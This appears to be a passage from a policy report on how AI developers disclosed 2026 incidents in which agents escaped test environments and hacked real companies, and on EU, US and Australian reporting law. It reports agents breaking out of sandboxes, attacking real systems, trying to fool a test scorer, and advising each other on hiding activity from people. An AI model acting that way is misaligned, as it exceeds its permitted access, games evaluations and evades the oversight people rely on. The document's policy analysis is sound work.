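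This sequence shows that a preliminary account can help even when its details don't fit the recipient's case. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sealed environment, while Anthropic's models had used a connection that was already open. Anthropic still found its cases because it searched for any model that was on the internet when it shouldn't have been, rather than for OpenAI's particular cause. OpenAI's final report came 36 days after its first post. If Anthropic had waited for that report before starting its review, Irregular's clients might not have heard about the connection before September.

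Anthropic could not offer a complete explanation itself. On 31 August, a month after publishing, it said its in-depth analysis was still under way. It later scanned 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which models had reached the open internet, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That much larger search confirmed that the supplier was the right one to warn, as Anthropic had done on 27 July.

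### How long Google waited

Google's delay was about four months if counted from the break-ins in May, or about seven weeks if counted from when Irregular notified it. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) uses the earlier start when its headline says Google kept the case quiet "for months". Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) puts Irregular's notice in late July. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the case on Friday 18 September, seven weeks or slightly more after that notice. As with the Philadelphia tip, the shorter figure is the fair one for judging candour, but it relies on the word of Google and Irregular, since nobody outside the two companies has checked when Google first knew.

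Google said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities, but gave no dates. It said it had not told the public because the model did no damage and stopped once it identified where it was. For the same reason, Google did not regard the case as misalignment, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bounty invites people to look and sets the limits, and these three companies had invited nobody.

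Google's silence probably did other operators less damage than the headlines suggest. When Google learned of the case, Irregular was already telling its other clients, and from 30 July anyone could read Anthropic's description of the same weakness. Anthropic had reported that one of its three models carried on after recognising that its target was real, and it warned against drawing conclusions from three cases. Three more cases from Google, in which the model stopped each time, would still have helped other laboratories judge whether they could rely on a model to stop itself. Google's decision to withhold them seems rather odd, since by its own account they reflected well on Gemini.

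### When a doubtful warning is worth sending

By 24 July Anthropic was close to certain about what had happened. A developer that has seen one strange log entry is not, and if it warns twenty other laboratories they may all spend a day looking for something that isn't there. A simple rule compares the two costs. Warn now if:

**p × r × d × f × H > C**

- **p** is the chance that the preliminary finding is right.
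- **r** is the number of incidents per week that the weakness would cause among the other operators.
- **d** is the number of weeks the developer would otherwise wait.
- **f** is the share of those incidents that a warning would prevent.
- **H** is the average harm from one incident.
- **C** is what it costs all the recipients together to check.

Suppose that the weakness would cause one incident every 20 weeks, so r is 0.05, and that the investigation needs another four weeks. The other operators should expect 0.2 incidents in that time. If a warning would prevent 80 per cent of them, it would prevent 0.16 incidents, which saves $320,000 if each incident costs $2 million. Checking costs $40,000, perhaps $2,000 of staff time at each of 20 laboratories. The warning is worth sending if p is above 40,000 ÷ 320,000, or 12.5 per cent. These values are invented, but with values like them, a developer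 should send a warning even if it thinks the warning is probably wrong.

The rule gives the wrong answer when the delay is short. With the same values and a three-day wait, a warning would prevent about $34,000 of harm, which is less than the cost of checking. Under the rule, a developer would stay silent for those three days even if it was certain. But the other operators will have to check on the fourth day anyway, so waiting saves them nothing.

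If the operators would check later anyway, once the developer had confirmed the finding, an early warning wastes their money only when the finding turns out to be wrong. The cost to count against the warning is therefore (1 − p) × C, not the whole of C, and the warning is worth sending once p exceeds C ÷ (r × d × f × H + C).

| Wait without a warning | Lowest p, simple rule | Lowest p, corrected rule |
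|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Never pays | 54% |
| 1 week | 50% | 33% |
| 2 weeks | 25% | 20% |
| 4 weeks | 12.5% | 11% |
| 8 weeks | 6.3% | 5.9% |

The two versions of the rule nearly agree for long waits. For short waits, the corrected version sensibly allows a developer with an even chance of being right to take a few days to check, but requires one that is already certain to tell other operators immediately. Anthropic's weekend delay did not meet that standard.

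Even the corrected version omits alarm fatigue. A developer that warned whenever p reached 12.5 per cent would be wrong seven times out of eight, and by the eighth warning the recipients might not be reading carefully. If that halved f, from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold in the simple rule would double to 25 per cent. Alarm fatigue also harms other developers, because the same recipients pay less attention to their good warnings. One remedy is to include the estimate of p in the warning, so that a laboratory running vulnerable tests this week can stop them, while one with nothing scheduled can wait for more information.

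How much a leaked warning would help attackers depends on what it contains. A message telling laboratories to check whether their hacking tests can reach the internet would be of little use to a criminal, but the names of three companies with weak passwords would be valuable. Other laboratories could check their own tests without the names and transcripts that Anthropic withheld.

C may also be too low, because a laboratory that finds a problem has to act on it. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its incident and could resume most of its evaluation work only in the week of 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Two months without those tests is a large loss for a body whose job is to find out what new models can do. Looking for a problem can take much less time, as Anthropic's two-day search suggests. A true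 finding justifies a pause, but a laboratory that pauses because of a false one loses far more than a day of staff time.

H is an average, so it doesn't show how widely the damage varies. Most of the break-ins in 2026 did modest damage, but an agent that reached a hospital's systems could do far more, and a small chance of that may outweigh everything else in the calculation. Finally, the rule adds up harms and benefits as if they all fell on one person. A developer that warns its rivals bears the embarrassment while they get most of the benefit, so it may stay silent even when the rule favors disclosure.

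### Ways to pass on a warning

**Direct notice** is the quickest and can carry the most detail, because a supplier knows its clients and can tell each one which of its tests ran on the faulty machines, and when. Irregular did this within days. Direct notice works only if the supplier has kept proper records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, considers an evaluator that discovers a faulty setup three months later. It proposes that contracts give clients the right to know whether their tests used that setup, and that every test leave a record like the one engineers keep when they change a live system.

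Transcripts are more awkward to share than dates, because they can reveal an unreleased model's abilities or a victim's weaknesses. Irregular wants the parties to agree on rules for sharing them before the next incident, which seems sensible, as lawyers are unlikely to draft such rules quickly during one. Direct notice misses anyone who isn't on the sender's list. A university that had built a similar test of its own would have heard nothing from Irregular.

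**Coordinated vulnerability disclosure** suits a flaw in a product. The finder tells the manufacturer first and publishes after an agreed period. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which acts as a go-between, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, even if there is no patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, allows 90 days. If the manufacturer issues a patch in that time, the team waits another 30 days before giving details, so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the first deadline is seven days.

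An agent that has broken into a system has already exploited the flaw, so the seven-day deadline is the closer comparison for an AI incident. OpenAI's report to JFrog fitted this procedure well. The Irregular cases didn't, because the faulty setup belonged to one company, which could correct it in an afternoon. The procedure also doesn't obviously cover a model's tendency to treat real systems as part of an exercise, because no patch will remove that tendency and the deadline is supposed to end with a patch.

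While the manufacturer works on the patch, the product's users usually hear nothing. In an AI incident, those users are the other operators. The problem is worse when several manufacturers are involved. In June 2017 Google's researchers told chip makers about the processor flaws later known as Meltdown and Spectre. The largest cloud companies had months to prepare, but many smaller ones learned of the flaws in January 2018, when the news leaked six days before the planned announcement. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team beforehand.

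In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial that addresses part of this problem. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the manufacturer's name, the product and its disclosure deadline, but no technical details. This way, users learn that a product they run has a flaw without attackers learning much more than that. An AI developer could do almost the same by naming the kind of test or tool affected and promising the details by a stated date.

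**Information sharing and analysis centres** circulate warnings within a single industry. American banks set up theirs in 1999, and hospitals, energy companies and others have their own. Members send in traces of an attack, such as network addresses or suspicious files, and the centre distributes them, often without naming the victim. A colour code shows who may see each message: red for the named recipients only, amber for their organisations and clients who need to know, green for the wider community and clear for anyone.

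These centres could reach organisations that a developer would struggle to contact individually. One of Anthropic's models probed about 9,000 targets before it got into one of them. Few of the owners would need a personal call, but a list of addresses and dates sent through the centres would let them check their logs. The centres are less suited to telling AI developers about each other's mistakes, because they developed in response to attacks from outside. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new centre for AI security threats, led by the Department of Homeland Security and intended for critical infrastructure. Many existing centres charge for membership, and a volunteer who maintains a small website is unlikely to belong to one.

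The Frontier Model Forum is the most relevant channel for telling other operators. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws in advanced models, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and capabilities that could endanger the public.

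All four developers in the Irregular incident had therefore signed. A message sent through the Forum on Friday 24 July could have reached OpenAI five days before Irregular's message did. The accounts published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular don't mention the Forum, so either nobody used it or nobody thought its use worth reporting. It is also unclear whether the agreement covers such a case. A supplier's badly configured network is not a flaw in a model, though a model's readiness to attack real companies might count as a dangerous capability. The members could settle this by adding incidents to the list.

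The Forum's agreement would still leave out Irregular, which had to act first, and government testers such as AISI. When it was signed, the members did not include xAI or any Chinese developer. Private channels like this also cannot reach a laboratory that nobody thought to invite, and that laboratory's tests may have the same fault.

A public post reaches those laboratories, and AISI has shown that one can be quick and specific. It published on 4 August, a week after detecting its incident. The Record notes that AISI named the models, counted the events and gave the times of detection, none of which Irregular had done ten days later. On 1 October AISI described its repairs, including tighter control of internet access and monitoring of tests while they run, and hoped the account would be "helpful for others doing similar work". Other operators could use the August report to decide whether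 to stop a test, and the October one to plan how to restart it.

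## What does European Union law require?

Irregular and its clients decided for themselves whom to warn and when. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, removes part of that choice by requiring some AI companies to report serious incidents to a regulator. Article 55 covers companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Article 73 covers makers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps to run a water supply. A company can comply with either article before it knows why an incident happened.

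### Article 73 puts the report before the investigation

Article 73 is the more detailed of the two. It requires a company to report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page.

The required link is between the system and the harm. Suppose that traffic-control software turns two lights green at once and a driver dies. Before it reports, the company has to find out whether its software set the lights, which a log might show within an hour, but it doesn't have to find out why the software did so.

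The company can't postpone the report indefinitely by studying the link, because Article 73 also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the company, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the serious incident. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. After a death, suspecting the link is enough to require a report.

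The Act's definition of a serious incident may leave a loophole. It covers only incidents that an AI system has directly or indirectly led to, so a company could argue that it knew about the driver's death but was not aware of a "serious incident" until it had traced the death to its software.

If the company doesn't have all the facts in time, it may send an incomplete report and add the rest later. It must then investigate "without delay", assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority that receives the report has seven days to take appropriate measures, so it may have to act before the company has finished.

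Article 73 also bars the company from any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. Until then, an engineer couldn't retrain the traffic software to see whether the fault disappeared. A company that wants to find the root cause before it contacts anyone may therefore be unable to do some of the work legally. The engineer could still read logs or test a copy, and because the rule concerns investigations, it shouldn't stop anyone from switching off a dangerous system.

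The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that should help authorities notice harmful patterns. Article 73 required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025, but the draft came out in late September.

None of the 2026 incidents described so far falls under Article 73. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page. In July, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73's own date may not have moved, because it is in a different chapter from the main requirements for high-risk systems. But it binds only the makers of those systems, who will probably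 have nothing to report under it until the other high-risk rules apply.

### Article 55 sets no number of days

The duty that matters for OpenAI and Anthropic is much shorter and has applied since 2 August 2025. *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report relevant information about them "without undue delay". Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm from a model's advanced capabilities. The experts who drafted the related code of practice expected only about 5 to 15 companies to be covered.

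The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, and to national authorities where appropriate. They must also cover "possible corrective measures". A developer can propose a measure, such as disconnecting test machines from the internet, without knowing why an agent misused the connection.

Article 55 doesn't define "undue delay". OpenAI could have argued that it needed the 29 days it spent on the Medicare case to establish the facts. A regulator could answer that a developer has relevant information on the first day, even if it has more by the twenty-ninth. Article 55 sets no maximum time for reporting. Unlike Article 73, it also doesn't expressly permit an incomplete report or include a rule about altering the system. The Act therefore gives the companies behind most of the 2026 incidents less guidance on the order of steps than it will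 give the makers of traffic software.

Neither article requires a company to tell an affected party or other operators. The report on DseWiki went to Brussels, and Article 55 did not oblige OpenAI to write to the wiki's moderator. Other laws, such as the GDPR, may require such notice in some cases.

The AI Office must also treat reports as confidential. Arnold and Llerena note that it could share some of them with governments outside the EU under Article 78(5), but only after reaching confidentiality agreements with those governments.

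### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the specific reporting deadlines that Article 55 lacks. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Developers of the most advanced models can use its Safety and Security chapter to show that they comply with Article 55. The chapter's deadlines largely follow those in Article 73.

| Stage | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, general-purpose models |
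|---|---|---|
| First report: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| First report: serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed separately | 5 days |
| First report: death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| First report: serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement | 15 days |
| Updates | No fixed interval | Every 4 weeks until the incident is resolved |
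| Final report | No fixed date | Within 60 days of resolution |

A power cut has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, probably because authorities can still do something about the power cut.

Under the Code, a company should report a root-cause analysis as well as the timeline, harm, affected parties and chain of events, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A company with two or five days to report will rarely have that analysis ready, so it would normally send it with an update or the final report. The final report is due within 60 days of the end of the incident, whether or not anyone has agreed on the cause. A company could delay this report by calling the incident unresolved, but it would then have to send the AI Office an update every four weeks.

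The Code's first deadline applies when a model has caused the harm or the company reasonably suspects that it has. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains this using the example of critical infrastructure. Suspicion is a useful trigger because a developer may see that its agent was present in a system long before it can prove what the agent did there.

The Code's opening principles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, address two of the obstacles to early reporting. They state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should reassure lawyers a little, though an American plaintiff could still use the same facts in court. They also state that evidence may be gone by the time a company learns of an incident, so the company has to keep records beforehand. Such records would have mattered in the Philadelphia case, where 72 days passed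 before anyone at Anthropic noticed the incident.

The Code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories, and says that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta was not on the list in April 2026. Of the four developers whose models broke out of Irregular's tests, Meta was therefore the only one that had not accepted the Code's deadlines. It must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying.

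A signatory that misses a deadline hasn't automatically broken the law, because the Code is only a way of showing compliance. But it would struggle to argue that a delay longer than the deadline it had accepted was not "undue". If OpenAI's agent had entered a European ministry's portal and the intrusion had counted as a serious breach, the Code's deadline would have expired by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

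### Was the Hugging Face break-in a "serious incident"?

According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act's definition of a serious incident covers four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague.

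The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. A platform for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure, and its staff restored the service in any case. The rights category might apply if the agents read personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but OpenAI and Hugging Face mainly described a loss of credentials and code.

That leaves harm to property. The agents copied private code, and Hugging Face had to spend weeks on forensic work. Whether this is "serious harm to property" depends on whether a court would count copied code and staff time as harm to property, and on how much of either it would consider serious.

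In a Lawfare article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting, If We're Lucky*, Fischer and Presta argue that the definition may well not cover the attack. They add that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but are not binding.

Like the guidelines, the Code covers major breaches such as cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes. So OpenAI had promised to report an event like this within five days, even though the Act may not have required it to report at all. If a court followed the Lawfare argument, Meta would have no obligation to report under either the Code or the Act.

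The wiki is an even harder case because nobody has shown that OpenAI's agents stole anything there or did measurable damage. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* concludes that no obvious deadline applies when a model does something nobody intended but causes no concrete harm. Many control incidents, in the American sense, would fit that description. The European list focuses on harm that has already happened, so a developer could leave out of its reports the near misses and minor intrusions that would warn a regulator of something worse.

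### Models still under test

OpenAI could also argue that the Act did not apply to the Hugging Face attack because the company was still testing the models. The main model was an unreleased research prototype, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion.

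On this reading, the law does not cover the most serious AI incident of the summer. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks this reading is probably correct and calls the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He points out that aviation accident investigators handle accidents on test flights as well as passenger flights.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were a real-world system. But OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sealed environment, and it is unclear whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world one when agents escape by accident. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex (2026) that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes.

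The Commission has offered two arguments for applying the Act. In September it told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, gives this some support. Under the recital, a model counts as on the market if its developer builds it into a product that it sells. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that there is an exception for purely internal uses, but that it does not cover models with systemic risk. The recital's support is limited because OpenAI had not built its prototype into any product.

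In October, a Commission official made the second argument, Punto Informatico reported. He said the AI Office would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. That would be a sensible rule, but the Act's text offers little support for it. The Act defines placing a model on the market as first making it available there, and a developer who loses control of a model has not made it available to anyone.

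A simpler argument is that an exemption for models not yet on the market would not obviously cover the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe on 11 July. OpenAI could reply that the prototype was mainly responsible for the incident.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". This uncertainty could delay disclosure, because a company with five days to report could spend all of them asking its lawyers whether a model was on the market. Küsters suggests that the Commission settle the matter through the Code, guidance or a separate reporting procedure for tests, any of which would be quicker than waiting for a court ruling.

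### What the Commission has done

OpenAI and Anthropic did not rely on the exemption in July. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and published the next day, so its briefing would have met the Code's five-day deadline. Anthropic identified its cases by 24 July and published on 30 July, so it may have met the deadline or missed it by a day, depending on when it informed the Commission. Nobody has said whether either briefing counted as a formal report.

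At that point the Commission could only ask for information. Its powers to compel answers and impose fines on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor companies and had opened a channel for whistleblowers. The experts who led work on the Safety and Security chapter had recommended such a channel a year earlier, along with expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. An engineer can use the channel to report partial facts that their employer would rather investigate first.

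The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Press coverage linked them to the summer's hacking incidents and reported more than 30 recipients. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The larger went to over 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The other went to an undisclosed group of developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring.

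The next step, in September, was OpenAI's report on the wiki. ABC Color reported that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, declined to say when it had arrived. Without the date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported when its staff learned of the incident or only after journalists started asking about it. TNW makes the same complaint, since whether a company has reported without undue delay depends mostly on the dates.

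Regnier also said that incident reports have to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures a company plans to take. That is reasonable for a final report, but applying the same standard to the first report could encourage companies to wait. The threat of fines may also encourage delay. A company that gives an incomplete answer to a formal request can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That fine applies to answers the Commission has demanded, not to preliminary notices under the Code, but cautious lawyers may still treat the two alike unless the Commission says plainly that it welcomes unfinished first reports.

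In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had met the office's panel of scientific experts on 9 October, and Punto Informatico reported that the requests followed the panel's advice. Punto Informatico called the requests an investigation, as did Fischer and Presta, who cite a Euronews report that the AI Office had found OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient.

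The Commission says it has "only sent requests for information". A request is a legally binding investigative tool, so the outlets were not entirely wrong. But a request comes before formal proceedings and doesn't mean the Commission has accused anyone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes such requests as the first of three powers that the office can use in sequence. According to Mondaq, the office can then evaluate a model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex, however, that the office cannot keep a model off the market and that its strongest sanction is a fine.

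The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. As of 4 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

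Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would be easier to argue than late reporting, because Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", while its clause on incident reports doesn't mention development. The Commission could therefore win its first case against OpenAI or Anthropic without settling how many days "without undue delay" allows.

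## What do the United States and Australia require?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's reporting duties. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November 2026 that no federal law clearly requires companies to report "breakouts", their term for incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Three states have passed reporting laws, but only California's is in force. The deadlines are short but apply to so few kinds of incident that they may not cover even the Hugging Face attack. In October, Australia was still considering whether to make reporting compulsory.

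### Three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), five days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

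The laws apply to companies that train "frontier" models, which are defined by the amount of computing used in training. The reporting duty also covers unreleased models, so a company can't argue that a prototype is exempt, as it might under the European law.

The details below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

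| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | Discovering a critical safety incident | Determining that one has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
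| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and any link to internal use of the model | The same | The same |
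| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | The same | The same |
| First anonymised public summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

A company doesn't have to give the cause in any of these reports. It may file an amended report if it learns more, but this is optional, so a state may never receive a final account. The staged systems used for aircraft and reactors, by contrast, follow the early notice with a fuller report. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* could fill this gap in New York, because it lets the new office consider rules requiring more information after an incident.

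New York's stricter reporting trigger was a late change. Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only when an incident had definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators instead secured a 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" test.

That test depends on which facts the company has learned, so the company can't postpone the deadline by putting off a conclusion about them, as it might under a rule that counts from awareness. New York's wording is a little weaker than Illinois's because it also includes a limit of 72 hours from a "determination", so a lawyer could argue that the company may count from the later date.

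All three laws forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest, reasonable early account that later proves wrong should therefore not break these laws, though it could still hurt the developer in another lawsuit.

The confidentiality rules may also reassure a company's lawyers. The laws require the 24-hour call to an authority, but they don't require a developer to tell affected parties or other operators. Each state may pass incident reports to other parts of government, but another laboratory with the same weakness might learn of the incident only from an annual summary with the names removed.

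In California the maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By comparison, OpenAI was spending $1 million every two days on its log review in October. Under both laws, the fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller developers of frontier models must report but face no fine if they don't.

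### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. It is any of these events:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
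3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered physical harm or massive damage. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under these laws.

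The 24-hour rule for emergencies has the same weakness, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose an agent gets loose in a hospital's network and could switch off equipment that patients depend on. Until a patient is injured, the rule requires the developer to call the authorities only if the agent also meets the deception test. Any sensible developer would call anyway, but an emergency law should cover that case.

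California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from such a risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, so they could report partial facts that their employer has no duty to report.

### Does the Hugging Face attack qualify?

In July, when only OpenAI's first account was available, Arnold and Llerena assessed whether the attack met this definition. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. They were uncertain, to different degrees, whether each of its three conditions was met.

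The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to complete its test with stolen information. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might instead have just used every means available, and nobody had yet said whether the agents tried to hide their actions. The METR investigation in August strengthened the case for deception, because it found that the agents had been looking for a way to fool the scorer.

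But the deception also has to be the means of subverting OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The agents got past the controls by exploiting software flaws, which isn't obviously deception, and the scorer they tried to deceive isn't obviously a control. OpenAI could argue that neither act meets the whole condition and that a regulator can't combine the two to meet it.

Arnold and Llerena considered the condition about tests arguably met. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to bring out hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

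They thought the condition about catastrophic risk would be the hardest to satisfy. A model that can hack on its own could do more damage than one that can't, but most improvements in ability increase the damage a model could do. The attack had caused limited financial harm, and they saw only a distant connection between it and an event that kills or injures dozens of people.

A regulator could reply by pointing to the laws' list of conduct that can make up a catastrophic risk. The list includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control, and the Hugging Face attack involved both. The regulator could also argue that agents that could run commands on 41 of one company's servers might do far more harm at a power company. This worry is reasonable, but the regulator would have to persuade a court that an attack with modest consequences "demonstrates"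 a much larger danger.

The agents on the German wiki exchanged advice on hiding their activity from people. This is clearer evidence of deception, but a defaced wiki is even harder to connect with a catastrophe. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout had clearly met the definition by the end of November.

### A report that needs the investigation first

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a company may have to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law requires a report. Without more information, a company often can't judge whether the agents acted deceptively or whether the event shows an increased risk to the public. They argue that reporting is meant to produce that information, so the law shouldn't require a company to have it beforehand.

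The dates of the Hugging Face case support them. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July. A 72-hour deadline starting that day would have expired on 23 July, and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. METR published its findings about the scorer on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI made the link. If those findings were needed to establish deception, OpenAI could say it had not "discovered" a critical safety incident before then.

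The three laws therefore appear to require early notice, but their definition can let a company find the root cause before it has to report. In California, the 15 days begin at discovery, so a slow investigation can delay the deadline. The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois only partly solves this problem. A few suspicious messages might support a reasonable belief that an agent hid something, but it is much less clear which early facts would support a reasonable belief that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

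A company must also explain in its report why the incident qualifies, which makes the problem worse. For an incident involving deception, it would have to argue in writing, perhaps within three days, that its own model had shown an increased risk of catastrophe. Few lawyers would allow that if the company could reasonably argue that the definition did not apply.

Incidents in the categories that require death, injury or massive damage are easier to recognise, but reporting them adds less information. As Arnold and Llerena point out, the government and the public will usually already know about a disaster on that scale.

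There is a case for a narrow definition. Companies were examining tens of thousands of incidents in September, and a state emergency agency would have struggled to read a report on each. SB 53's opening findings also mention the legislature's wish to avoid burdening smaller companies. But a narrow definition could depend on whether an agent has entered somebody else's server, which an engineer can often tell from a log, rather than on the agent's deceptiveness or a forecast of catastrophe.

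Lawmakers in New York bargained over whether the deadline should be 15 days or 72 hours, but its length would have made little difference in the 2026 cases. OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face attack one day after making the connection, so it would have met the deadline under any of the three laws. In the Medicare case it waited 29 days, but nobody was hurt and there was no sign of catastrophic risk, so probably none of the deadlines would have applied.

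### Duties to investors and to people whose data leaks

Some older American laws apply to AI companies as they do to others. Under an SEC rule, a listed company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material to investors, according to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA. The company may make that decision well after discovering the incident. The SEC expects it to decide without unreasonable delay but sets no specific number of days.

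The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but it doesn't have to explain the cause.

This rule is a poor fit for AI incidents because it is based on harm to the company's investors. A model entering three companies' systems and stopping would hardly have changed shareholders' view of Google's listed parent company, but it could matter a great deal to those three companies. The rule also doesn't cover every developer. Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public in late October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*.

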